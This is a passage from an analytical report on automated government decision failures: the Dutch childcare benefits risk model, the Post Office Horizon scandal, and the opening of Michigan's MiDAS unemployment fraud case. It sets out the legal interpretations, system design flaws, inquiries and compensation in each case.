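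The law set many conditions, including a signed contract and a contribution from the parents' own money, but did not state what should happen if a parent missed one. The Benefits Office decided this itself, according to *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report by the second committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. In a memo of December 2009, an employee argued that parents who did not pay their full contribution had no right to any benefit. One of the employee's arguments relied on the dictionary meaning of *tegemoetkoming*, the statute's word for the benefit. The word means a partial reimbursement, so the employee reasoned that parents who bore no costs themselves could not be receiving one.

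The other argument was mathematical. Suppose a family has €10,000 of childcare costs and a 96% reimbursement rate, so it receives €9,600 and should pay €400. If it doesn't pay the €400, its real costs were €9,600, which entitles it to only €9,216 and leaves a contribution of €384. If it doesn't pay that either, the office must calculate again. After *n* calculations the benefit is €10,000 × 0.96ⁿ. After 148 it is below €24, the smallest sum the office pays out, so the family receives nothing.

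This works only for parents who would never pay anything. If the family had paid €300 of its €400, its real costs were €9,900 and its correct benefit was €9,504, so it had received €96 too much. Under the all-or-nothing approach it owed €9,600, a hundred times as much. Staff treated a missing signature or a wrong date of birth the same way. Some families had to repay more than €100,000.

The state's lawyers advised in the same month that each case needed individual assessment, but they also thought it defensible to set the benefit to zero and then let parents prove their costs. The office chose to set the benefit to zero, which put the burden of proof on the parents. In August 2011 the highest court for benefit cases, a division of the Council of State, accepted the office's reading of the law. From December 2012 the court applied that reading to parents who had accounted for part of their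 costs. It also interpreted another provision as requiring the office to reclaim every overpayment in full.

In October 2012, officials warned Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) for finance, that in one case a large group of parents would face debts of one or two years' salary. Weekers agreed to reclaim only the unpaid contributions, but after the court ruled for the office, his officials concluded that the law required full recovery. The Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for the childcare law, declined to change it, and recovery began in June 2013. Peter Veld, then head of the tax administration, later testified that he could have gone further and refused. Independent legal advice would probably have cleared this rule, because the highest court had already approved it, though such advice might have stopped Robodebt.

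### A model launched over a long weekend

The Benefits Office wanted to check applications before paying them instead of years later. That was a sensible aim, since late checks were one reason the debts grew so large. In 2012 it invited Capgemini, Deloitte and McKinsey to present ideas and chose Deloitte, which was to develop a risk model and equip the office to run and validate it. The model then went from plan to live use within two weeks:

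- 16 April 2013: the office's managers decided to develop the model further as a pilot.
- 21 April: a television programme reported that people from Bulgaria were committing benefit fraud.
- 25 April: Veld, the office's director Gerard Blankestijn and Paul Veringmeier, who led its enforcement and intelligence team, decided to speed up the work.
- 27–30 April: staff developed the model, tested it and began using it, over the weekend of King Willem-Alexander's inauguration.

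Blankestijn testified that the political and media uproar was the reason for the hurry. Several ordinary checks disappeared along the way.

| Check | What happened in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Functional design | Nobody wrote one |
| Data protection assessment | Deloitte left it to the office, which did not do one |
| Legal basis for reusing data | Staff discussed it and decided that data collected to pay benefits could also feed the model |
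| Test of the risk indicators | Staff chose indicators from experience, and nobody tested whether they predicted errors |
| Pilot | The office put the model into use at once |

Veringmeier said in his defence that data protection assessments did not exist at the time. He has a point, since EU law made them compulsory only in 2018. But the defence is weak, because the privacy law in force in 2013 already required officials to handle personal data properly and only where necessary. The data protection authority later found that the office had broken that law.

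### What the model scored and what the reviewer saw

The model scored each new application on the risk that it was incorrect. Amnesty International describes how it worked, relying mainly on the data protection authority's investigation. The developers had compared past applications that officials had classed as correct with those classed as incorrect. Several dozen indicators, such as income and living alone, each added points to the score according to their weight. The more an application resembled past incorrect ones, the higher it scored. The office automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant.

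The civil servant reviewing a file did not learn why its score was high, so they could not discount a score that rested on a bad indicator, and they had no particular fact to check. But under the all-or-nothing approach, almost any flaw in the file was enough to take away the whole benefit.

The office suspended a parent's payments as soon as the parent was selected, then asked for evidence of entitlement, often without explaining which document was missing. The reviewer could label the parent a fraudster for any error, however small. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the office added "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, and the parent lost the right to repay in instalments. A family with several children in day care could easily receive more than €10,000 a year.

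Blankestijn testified that the office had ordered a self-learning model. In a 2016 presentation, however, Deloitte noted that the office was not regularly feeding the model new cases, and that staff were using its risk scores in more and more ad hoc operations without understanding them. The evidence given to the Tweede Kamer's committee suggests a more ordinary problem than the model's capacity to change by itself, which Amnesty International treats as a central danger.

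The new cases added to the training data came partly from applications the model itself had selected for checking. Staff who mostly check single parents will mostly find errors made by single parents. If those results go back into the training data without correction, the model will rate single parents as riskier each time it is retrained. The committee found such a feedback loop and proposed also checking some applications at random, which would also have shown how often a high score was right.

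### How nationality entered

One indicator raised the score of applicants who were not Dutch citizens. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which officials used to tell how long a person had been in the country. Deleting the citizenship indicator would therefore not have removed migration background from the scores.

Before the model existed, a 2010 memo proposed a scoring scheme that gave applicants 10 points for a foreign nationality and 30 for Nigerian or Dominican nationality, and subtracted 50 for having assets.

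The Dutch government told Amnesty International that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this, because a yes-or-no question about citizenship still sorts people by nationality. The office had a legal reason to record nationality, because a foreign applicant needs a valid residence permit. But a parent with a permit has the same right to the benefit as a Dutch parent, so citizenship does not indicate whether the application is correct.

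The data protection authority reported in July 2020, and its fine decision, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), followed on 25 November 2021. It fined the finance minister €2.75 million for three violations:

- keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality, from at least January 2016 to June 2020;
- using nationality for an indicator in the risk model, from at least March 2016 to October 2018;
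- using nationality to look for organised fraud, from at least January 2016 to February 2019.

The authority called the second and third discriminatory. The first involved about 110,000 people in January 2020, of whom 3,400 had applied for childcare benefit. Computable, a Dutch IT publication, reported that the tax administration should have deleted those records in January 2014. According to a letter to parliament, the state secretary for finance accepted the authority's conclusions (Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021)).

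Besides using the model, the office could select anyone who claimed more than €20,000 a year, under a separate rule that staff called "high benefit, high risk". The tax administration had borrowed the rule from VAT checks. Low-income parents with several children in childcare receive the largest benefits, so the rule selected the poorest claimants.

| | Highest selection run | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
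| Dutch nationality | 78.8% | 95.5% |
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least 200 hours of childcare | 34.7% | 1.2% |

The income gap is far wider than the nationality gap. The government attributed part of the pattern to the design of the benefit but could not rule out bias. These figures measure who was selected, but not how many of them had made a mistake.

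### Group investigations, and what the model added

Many families came under suspicion because of their childminding agency or their nationality. In August 2013 the tax administration set up a team, known as CAF, to follow up tips about "facilitators" of fraud, such as childminding agencies. In a case codenamed Hawaii, the Benefits Office decided in September 2014 to stop benefits for clients of an agency in Eindhoven, and the parents then had to prove that they were entitled to the money. In 2017, after the parents' lawyer had raised the alarm, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. In another operation, a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led officials to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

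The harm therefore had three sources. The interpretation of the law determined how much parents owed. Group investigations selected parents because of their childcare agency or nationality, and the model selected others because of their score. The first large recoveries date from 2008–2010, well before the model existed, and CAF did not use the model to choose its cases. The model made poor and foreign parents more likely to be subjected to a rule that was already ruinous.

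The routes were not fully separate. Officials added risk scores to the tips that CAF received, and the office used the scores to choose addresses for joint neighbourhood inspections with other agencies. The government told parliament in December 2021 that the model had played no part in the Benefits Office's CAF investigations, and corrected this in April 2022.

### Savings targets and a business case

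The model's original purpose was to find applications likely to contain mistakes, so that fewer parents would face large repayments later. The committee found that officials then confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

In 2010 the parties forming a new government budgeted for €180 million in savings from tougher enforcement across social security, which created pressure to find fraud. The government's economic forecasters had calculated this figure by adding 29,180 welfare fraud cases to 27,000 violations in employee insurance schemes and multiplying the total by €3,200, an average three months' benefit. The welfare figure included suspected cases and counted any failure to report information as fraud. Officials warned that the savings were unrealistic. The tax administration thought it could recover €10 million a year from childcare benefit, but the figure was raised to €25 million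 under pressure from the finance ministry and the prime minister's ministry.

In the summer of 2013 the Benefits Office agreed a business case for more supervision. The ministries responsible for the benefits gave it €25 million a year and expected it to save at least that much by paying out less in benefits. The money funded measures that included four extra teams, with about 100 new staff, which mainly handled applications the model had selected. The teams found little fraud but still had to earn back their cost, so they began pursuing ordinary mistakes.

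In September 2018 the office was falling short of its target. Its managers ordered 2,000 extra checks on people claiming more than €20,000, because refusing a larger claim counted for more toward the target, and took staff from the department that handled objections. In December the office postponed 1,950 objections by six weeks, which also delayed the reversal of wrong decisions until the next year and so improved the 2018 result. Monique van de Bospoort, the manager responsible, testified that the team wanted to get rid of the target but expected discussions with the ministries to be easier if it met the target first.

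As with Robodebt, success was measured in money, so a wrong refusal counted as a gain. An advisory committee chaired by the former minister Piet Hein Donner compared the arrangement to an official topping up his salary from the fines he imposes, and called it a form of moral corruption.

### Who inside the tax administration was responsible

The office ran the model itself, so it could not blame a vendor for the outputs. Veld, Blankestijn and Veringmeier decided to launch it early. Staff from supervision, policy and customer service supplied the indicators, and Deloitte supplied the statistical method. From 2016 van de Bospoort was responsible for enforcement and the extra teams. The data protection authority held the finance minister legally responsible.

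It is harder to find anyone who was accountable for whether the scores were right. Deloitte's 2016 presentation criticised how the office handled responsibility for the quality of risk selection. Deloitte has an interest in that account, and the presentation was its own internal document, but the lack of tests supports it. The 2024 committee wrote that it had looked more for causes than for people to blame, so it did not make findings against individuals as the Robodebt inquiries did.

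### Two parliamentary reports

The first committee, set up in July 2020, questioned witnesses under oath and presented its report, "Ongekend onrecht" ("Unprecedented injustice"), on 17 December (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie*, 2020). It had to establish what ministers and senior officials had known about the harsh approach to fraud. Its chair said that these ministers and officials had had several opportunities to prevent, reduce or repair the harm (Van Dam, *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, 2020). The tax publication Nextens summarised the verdict as a failure by the cabinet, parliament, two ministries, the courts and the tax administration.

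The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Alongside its response to the report, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (Rijksoverheid, 2021), it decided to pay victims a flat sum of €30,000 quickly.

The second committee had more time and wider scope. It demanded internal memos and emails, interviewed people privately, and held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023. Its official English summary, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concludes that all three branches of government had been blind to the treatment of citizens, that the tax administration had acted unlawfully, that the courts had failed to protect people, and that the same thing could happen again.

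The committee severely criticized parliament, whose members had often spotted the flaws in bills and then voted for them. An amendment to add a hardship clause to the general law on benefits, debated in 2005, never came to a vote. Weekers testified that in 2013 he wanted to spare parents from repaying their benefits in full but had no such clause to use. In May 2013 a motion of no confidence in him over the Bulgarian fraud failed, and members pressed for stricter measures although fraud had not increased. The committee also credited persistent members and journalists with bringing the scandal to light.

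A Dutch committee of inquiry can summon anyone, including ministers, and witnesses who lie can be prosecuted for perjury. The public learned about the inauguration weekend and the 2018 checks through these powers. But the committee's members judge the institution they belong to. The committee partly dealt with this by commissioning researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam to study the public debate, though it decided which of their findings to adopt. Five of its eight members also lost their places after elections, before the report was finished. The report's tone suggests that the conflict of interest did not make the committee lenient, but an outside body would not have had this conflict.

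The committee also could not measure the model's error rate. The finance ministry handed over scoring programs and two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, but not the model's inputs, the model itself or the results of its runs. The committee therefore could not reconstruct how the model had worked, whereas outsiders have been able to examine welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam. Its report is more accurate where it says the model's relevance to fighting fraud was unclear than in its conclusions, which call the model ineffective because nobody had validated the indicators. An untested indicator may still predict errors. The model's precision remains unknown, as does the number of ruined families whose cases went to a reviewer because of a risk score.

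### How many victims

The government first expected several thousand victims. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward, according to Amnesty International, and 19,000 of them had received €30,000 or more. By June 2026 the number compensated had reached 44,000.

That total is now in dispute. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) summarizes an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which drew on internal emails and memos and on seven people close to the compensation scheme. These sources said that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. The government had compensated parents on the ground that the office had stopped their benefit without first sending a letter, leaving them no chance to respond. The office's records showed that many of them had received letters. The government's audit service confirmed in 2026 that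 the records were accurate, but ministers had earlier kept the officials who assessed claims from using them.

The finance ministry did not explicitly deny the report. It replied that nobody could know the number without reassessing every file, and that it had assumed the records were incomplete and chosen to believe the parents. If NRC's sources are right, at most 24,000 of those compensated met the scheme's own test. But the test was about procedure. A parent who received a letter could still have had to repay a whole year's benefit over a missing signature, so failing the test does not prove the office treated her fairly.

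## A public inquiry and a trial: the Post Office's Horizon system

British Post Office branches have used Horizon since 1999 to sell stamps, take bill payments and keep their accounts. Its software follows fixed rules, and it did not score people or choose whom to investigate. It belongs beside the Australian and Dutch systems because the Post Office treated Horizon's balances as proof. If Horizon showed that a branch should hold more cash than the till contained, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, who ran the branch under contract. Between 2000 and autumn 2013, the Post Office also prosecuted subpostmasters and other branch workers in England and Wales. It told the courts that Horizon's data showed real losses, which only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain.

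About 555 claimants sued the Post Office over Horizon. In December 2019, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), answered 15 agreed questions about whether the software worked, in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a statutory inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, has so far published one volume of its final report. It found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that the Post Office had wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses that never happened.

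### How a software fault became a debt

A branch closed its books every four or five weeks, in a routine that left the subpostmaster little choice:

1. At the start of the period, Horizon's record of cash and stock matched what was in the branch.
2. Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery, and calculated what the branch should hold at the end.
3. The subpostmaster counted the cash and stock and typed in the totals.
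4. If the count was too low, Horizon reported a shortfall.
5. If the shortfall was under £150, the subpostmaster had to put that amount into the till. If it was larger, they could pay at once or, from 2005, "settle centrally", which meant paying over time or losing it from their pay.
6. The branch could not trade in the next period until the subpostmaster had completed a statement based on Horizon's figures.

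Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. A Fujitsu witness agreed in court that this was a deliberate design choice. A subpostmaster could call a helpline, but Horizon kept no record of the dispute.

A fault from 2005 shows how the calculation in the second step could go wrong. When a clerk sold several postage labels at once, Horizon sometimes failed to reset the quantity to one before the payment screen, so it multiplied the cash received by the number of labels. Suppose a customer buys three labels for £6 in total and pays with a £10 note. Horizon records £30 and shows £24 in change due. If the clerk gives £24 instead of £4, the till is £20 short.

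Double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as two matching amounts, would not reveal this error. Horizon's books would show £30 coming in, £24 going out and £6 of labels sold, which balances. Only counting the cash would show that something was wrong, but not why. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, noted that a branch might never recover the money, because the customer had left with it.

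Other faults caused shortfalls only when someone also made a mistake. In August 2010 a fault interrupted sales of credit for Lyca, a mobile phone brand, before the customer's voucher printed. When the subpostmaster logged back in, they had to enter whether the sale had gone through. If they wrongly answered yes, Horizon recorded a £20 sale the branch had not been paid for, and the subpostmaster owed £20. The Post Office could call this user error, but the mistake was possible only because the software had failed first.

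Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, suspected that a software change of 24 October 2005 had caused the postage fault. A subpostmaster reported the problem on 4 November, and Fujitsu released a fix on 18 November. After another report on 6 December, Fujitsu discovered that it had missed a whole group of branches. Acceptance tests in 1999 could not have found a fault that appeared six years later. To catch it, the Post Office would have needed to test each new release and check that every branch had received it.

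Worden argued that the Post Office would soon have noticed serious faults, because a bug would strike many branches often and produce a visible pattern. That is reasonable for simple bugs, but Fraser rejected the argument because the fault records showed that some errors appeared only when several things coincided, such as a clerk working at a particular speed or a connection dropping at a precise moment. One of these, the Callendar Square bug, stayed in the system for five years.

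The Post Office's main safeguard was to compare Horizon's records with those of outside organisations, such as banks. When the records disagreed, staff sent the branch a transaction correction. They issued more than 100,000 of these each year from 2006. Worden counted the corrections as a reason to trust Horizon, but the judge excluded them because people made them outside the system. The corrections could also be wrong, and the Post Office upheld only 77% of the disputed ones involving the bank Santander.

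### From benefits card to branch accounts

The accounting system that prosecutors later relied on began in the 1990s as Pathway, a joint project planned by the Post Office, the Department of Social Security and the computer company ICL. It was meant at least partly to pay benefits by card. At the time, claimants used paper books, which branch staff stamped and exchanged for cash. In May 1996 ICL Pathway, a unit ICL had formed for the project, won the contract for the card, and a pilot started in a small number of branches that year. Fujitsu partly owned ICL and later absorbed it.

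The card never went into national use. The benefits department withdrew, and the partners abandoned the joint scheme in 1999. ICL Pathway attributed the failure to "greater than expected complexity". In July 1999 the Post Office's branch business and ICL Pathway agreed instead to automate the branches with what they had built. They began the rollout in about September and finished it by early 2002.

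That left about two months between the new agreement and the start of the rollout. The department that wanted a benefits card had withdrawn, and the Post Office now needed the system mainly for its counters and branch accounts. Fraser thought this history helped to explain why Horizon was so complicated, because its developers kept adding services to a design begun for another purpose. A change that large is a good reason to reopen the business case and the specification. The pilot started in 1996, when the project was still meant to produce a benefits card, so it could not replace a fresh trial of the accounts.

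Developers were also still finding faults during the rollout. Testing in early 2000 revealed several regression bugs, in which a change to the software breaks something that used to work. In September 2000 a tester reported that a training counter froze and that some daily reports had disappeared. A developer replied that the tester had combined two software packages that might depend on others, and should have used a standard build. The Post Office argued that the test had been set up badly and that there was no regression, but the judge disagreed. Either way, Fujitsu's staff had not agreed on which version they were testing.

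The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show gains and losses that were not real. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that this first version could make such errors. Fujitsu's staff therefore had information that bore directly on whether the Post Office should accept the system. Because the contract allowed a review instead of a trial, the Post Office's protection depended heavily on what Fujitsu told it.

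The Post Office may also have had a warning from its earlier software. Coast FM's *Investigate miscarriage of justice and quash Post Office Capture convictions, MPs say* (2026) reports that up to 2,500 branches used an accounting program called Capture in the 1990s. A parliamentary committee has since reported evidence that Capture had flaws similar to Horizon's. If anyone had checked Capture's unexplained shortfalls against bank records or physical counts, the findings would have given the Post Office something obvious to test for in Horizon.

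Fraser did not rule on the purchase itself, and the contract between the Post Office and Fujitsu came up only in connection with what Fujitsu charged for data. The inquiry has taken evidence on how the system reached the branches, including the contract, but it has not yet published findings on the choice of ICL Pathway or on the terms of acceptance in 1999.

### Fujitsu held the records and the Post Office prosecuted

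An agency that accuses someone normally has the evidence, or can get it. The Post Office made the accusations, but usually only Fujitsu could find out whether the software had caused a shortfall.

| | Subpostmaster | Post Office | Fujitsu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of each key pressed at the counter | No access | Had to ask Fujitsu, which charged for requests | Held it |
| Fault reports and log of known errors | No access | Relied on Fujitsu's diagnosis | Wrote and kept them |
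| Changing a branch's records | Through ordinary counter entries | Only from inside the branch, with a special login | Remotely, without the subpostmaster knowing |
| Deciding to demand money or prosecute | None | Decided | Supplied data |

Subpostmasters could print a log of their own transactions on a till roll, at first for 42 days and later for 60. In an earlier trial, a Post Office witness used the size of the courtroom to show how long the roll would be for one busy day. Even a subpostmaster who read the whole log could not have traced a fault in the central systems from it, and the experts on both sides agreed that some causes were impossible to identify from the branch.

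Fujitsu's remote access weakened the records further. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, said that support staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts that would look as though the subpostmaster had made them. Fujitsu's witnesses eventually accepted that he was right. One type of user account, APPSUP, let its holder do almost anything to the data. Fujitsu's whole specialist support team had this access for years, although according to the company's own documents they should not have.

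Staff used that account 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, roughly once every working day. Fujitsu had no logs of such access before 2009. Until July 2015, its logs showed only when a user had logged on and off, not what the user had done. The auditor Ernst & Young raised concerns about these controls in 2011, but Fujitsu did not correct them promptly.

Fraser found that this access could materially affect a branch's accounts and sometimes had. He did not find that it had caused any particular subpostmaster's loss, but the missing logs made that impossible to rule out. A prosecutor who relies on an accounting record needs to know who could change it, and the Post Office could not have established that from Fujitsu's logs.

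The Post Office relied on information from Fujitsu that was not always accurate. Documents in the case showed Fujitsu staff discussing whether to tell the Post Office about certain problems. This partly excuses the Post Office, but it also had opportunities to find out for itself and turned down at least one.

On 1 July 2016 the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, read an online article about a Horizon error and asked two senior colleagues for a point-by-point report. One of them, Rob Houghton, called for an urgent review but told staff to "stand down" later the same day. The Post Office redacted the explanation for this, and none of its witnesses gave one. The judge could think of no justifiable reason for dropping the review. In July 2016 the Post Office's board also approved a strategy paper that described the organisation's IT as not fit for purpose. On 28 July the Post Office's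 solicitors told the claimants that the investigations had consistently pointed to "human error or dishonest conduct in branches".

A buyer that also prosecutes has to manage its supplier, defend a large investment and reassure its branches, which conflicts with deciding whether the supplier's product is reliable enough to convict someone. The Post Office was also the alleged victim. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, separate authorities brought the cases, but most of those cases also relied on Horizon data. An independent prosecutor is therefore not enough if the prosecutor also assumes that the computer is right.

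### The presumption that a computer was working

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working properly until someone produces evidence that it was not. Judges developed this rule, which the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed that requirement in the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999, and SCL's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* (2025) traces the present position to that Act. Horizon started reaching branches in the same year.

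The presumption is modest in principle. The prosecution still has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and once the defence produces some evidence of a fault, the prosecution has to deal with it. For most machines the rule saves time, since no engineer has to testify that a clock works. But a subpostmaster who wanted to challenge Horizon needed evidence of a fault, and that evidence was in Fujitsu's error log. In practice the rule shifted the burden onto the person least able to meet it, much as Robodebt did when it asked people for old payslips.

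The Post Office's argument that Horizon was "extremely unlikely" to cause a shortfall made the evidence look stronger than it was. Suppose 10,000 branches each close their books 12 times a year, producing 120,000 sets of accounts. Suppose software faults create a false shortfall in one set in 1,000, and thefts create a real one just as often. Horizon would then be right about 99.9% of all accounts, but 120 of the 240 shortfalls would be false, so half of the people with a shortfall would have done nothing wrong.

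As with the hypothetical fraud detector, precision is poor because real wrongdoing is rare. The numbers here are invented, but the reasoning matches how Fraser framed the question. He started from a branch that already had an unexplained shortfall and asked whether Horizon was an extremely unlikely cause. He concluded that it was not, and that throughout 2000 to 2017 there was a material risk that Horizon had caused such a shortfall.

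On 21 January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened its call for evidence on changing the rule. In September 2026 the government still listed the call as closed, without an outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force. Probable Futures, an academic research project that responded to the call, called both section 69 and the presumption outdated, partly because courts now see outputs from AI systems that estimate probabilities.

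Restoring section 69 alone would probably not have saved the subpostmasters. Fujitsu would have supplied the witness to confirm that the computer was working, and its staff were sometimes too quick to blame users. A rule requiring prosecutors to disclose the supplier's error log, its record of remote access and the full audit data for the branch would have given the defence evidence to test.

### What the trial settled

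The lawsuit established that Horizon had created false shortfalls in real branches many times, which individual defendants had been unable to prove. Each side called an expert and could cross-examine the other's witnesses. Worden, the Post Office's expert, accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting discrepancies. Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, argued for many more, and the judge also found more than 12.

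Fraser reached a different view of each version of the system:

- **Legacy Horizon, 2000 to 2010:** "not remotely robust".
- **Horizon Online, 2010 to 2017:** slightly better, but with a significant number of bugs, particularly up to 2015. Its reliability did not justify the Post Office's confidence.
- **HNG-A, from 2017:** far more robust, as both experts agreed, partly because the Post Office had found earlier bugs in live use and Fujitsu had fixed them.

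Adversarial questioning was useful because it tested the Post Office's claims against Fujitsu's working documents. The Post Office told the court that there was no evidence of a bug in the foreign currency software and that each problem was user error. Fujitsu's log of known errors contained the sentence "There is a bug in the code". The bug's effect was small (about four pence on a £1,000 purchase), but the Post Office's claim was false. Disputes over disclosure also mattered, since Fujitsu produced several thousand entries from its error log during the trial and well after it.

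Unlike an inquiry report, a judgment also binds the parties, so after December 2019 the Post Office could no longer tell those claimants that Horizon was extremely unlikely to have caused a shortfall. An inquiry can criticise people and recommend payments, but it cannot decide that one side owes the other money. In 2020 the judgment also led the courts to quash the first convictions, the police to open an investigation, and the government to announce the review that became the inquiry.

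The judgment was forceful, but it answered a narrow set of questions. Fraser did not rule on any individual subpostmaster's loss, on whether the prosecutions were proper, or on who at the Post Office had known what. He could not say how often Horizon had produced errors, because neither company had kept the necessary records. He also could not say which of the many companies that supplied parts of the system was responsible for a given bug. The trial also depended on claimants who could organise and pay for a hard-fought case. While it was under way, the Post Office asked Fraser to step down, which delayed the experts' evidence by several weeks.

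The inquiry can revisit points on which the two sides agreed at trial, and it has already done so. Williams first accepted that the current version of Horizon was much more reliable than its predecessors. He now writes that this assumption may not be wholly justified, because Fujitsu and users of the system have given him evidence against it. Neither side had reason to dispute the current version's reliability at trial, since the claims concerned earlier years.

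### What the inquiry has found so far

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report, published in July 2025, covers the human impact of the scandal and the compensation schemes. The inquiry put these first so that victims would not have to wait for the rest. In the introduction, Williams said he was satisfied that a number of employees of both companies knew that Horizon Online, the second version, could show false gains and losses. He also found that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction" that data from the first version was always accurate. The inquiry left the detailed account of how this happened, and of who was to blame, to the later volumes.

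In mid-November 2026 the inquiry's website still described those volumes as work in progress. The inquiry will publish them together, and it must first give anyone it criticises a reasonable chance to respond. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026), by a journalist who has followed the case, reported that this stage would not finish before 31 August and might run into the autumn. The volumes were still unpublished on 1 December. The passages above are Williams's findings, but until the volumes appear, the witness statements and documents from the hearings are evidence he may accept or reject.

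The police have their own investigation, Operation Olympos, and are waiting for the final report before they recommend charges. According to headlines of 30 November on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, they are focusing on 15 suspects.

### Who is paying for it

By January 2026, more than 11,300 claimants had received a total of £1.44 billion, while 2,434 people were waiting for a full settlement and 1,528 for a first offer, according to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (13 March 2026). The Independent's *Anger as Fujitsu 'yet to contribute a penny'* (2026) put the projected total at about £2 billion, including legal and administrative costs.

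The committee was most critical of the scheme for people who had repaid shortfalls without being convicted. Claims that needed a full assessment took 450 days on average, two and a half times the target. First offers were routinely too low, and one appeal raised an award from £20,000 to £854,000. The Post Office still ran this scheme, so people were claiming compensation from the organisation that had demanded the money.

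The Post Office's chairman, Nigel Railton, told the committee that he wanted to hand over every case in the scheme except those taking a fixed sum of £75,000. The minister responsible replied that his department lacked the staff and expertise to take them. By 26 May, Railton (2026) was defending the Post Office's continued handling of the remaining cases. His *Letter from the Post Office relating to the Committee's report* cited faster processing and reported payments of £1.03 billion to 11,785 claimants. That is less than the committee's total, presumably because it excludes government-run schemes.

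Fujitsu had contributed nothing by March 2026. One of its directors, Paul Patterson, had told the Business and Trade Committee about two years earlier that the company had a "moral obligation" to help pay, and the chair repeated the remark to him at a hearing on 6 January. The MPs wanted a substantial interim payment immediately and noted that Fujitsu was still increasing its income from the public sector. In July, McDougall (2026) wrote in *Letter from the Minister for Small Business and Economic Transformation* that the government was pressing Fujitsu for a substantial contribution, which would depend on the inquiry's next report. He also promised to resolve the overwhelming majority of claims by the end of 2026. On 11 November, Computer Weekly suggested in a headline that a decision on Fujitsu's contribution would come "very soon", but for now public money is paying for the failure of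 the system Fujitsu built and ran.

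## Audits and lawsuits: Michigan's unemployment fraud system

People whom Michigan accused of benefit fraud sued the vendors as well as the officials who had hired them, whereas the British subpostmasters sued the Post Office.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could accuse a claimant of fraud, set the penalty and start collecting the money without any official looking at the case. It applied the agency's "logic trees", fixed rules that led from a few facts to a finding. The fullest account of how the logic trees worked is Judge David Lawson's December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

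### How a mismatch became a debt

| Step | What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | An employer's records did not match a claim, or the employer disputed it | Software, or an employee who opened the case |
| Questionnaire | The agency asked the claimant to explain | Always software |
| Finding | No reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, meant fraud. So did certain answers | Software, usually at night, or an employee applying the same logic trees |
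| Notices | The claimant received two notices and a list of overpayments, with a penalty of two to four times the sum overpaid | Software |
| Collection | After 30 days without an appeal, the claimant received a demand with interest, then lost tax refunds | Software |
| Wages | The agency took money from the claimant's pay | Employees, who checked only whether payments were late |

A fraud finding required that the claimant had knowingly misled the agency or hidden something. MiDAS could not tell whether anyone had done so, and its rules treated a failure to reply as proof. A claimant who did reply was still found to have committed fraud if she chose the wrong multiple-choice answer, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information. The news site Bridge Michigan found in court records and testimony that one such answer was "I needed the money".

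Much therefore depended on whether people saw the questionnaire. MiDAS reviewed claims that were several years old. It posted questionnaires to online accounts that most people checked only while they were claiming, or the agency mailed them to addresses that people had left. Unlike the agency's previous form, the questionnaire did not set out the facts behind the accusation or warn that failure to reply would lead to a fraud finding.

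Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead claimant in the lawsuit, received benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014, MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her account, which she did not answer. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The agency reversed the finding in 2017.

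Many accusations came from averaging income as Robodebt did, except that Michigan's agency divided a quarter's wages by 13 weeks. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* describes the case of Kevin Grifka, who earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off in February. According to his lawsuit, the agency spread that sum over the whole quarter at $723.62 a week, so he appeared to be working while he drew benefits.

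A fourfold penalty then multiplied any mistake. MiDAS recorded that another claimant, Khadija Cole, had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, and treated $362 of each week's benefit as an overpayment. The alleged overpayments totaled $4,706, and the penalty added $18,824. Cole later admitted fraud in an agreed judgment during her bankruptcy, so her case shows how large the penalties could be but does not prove that she owed nothing.

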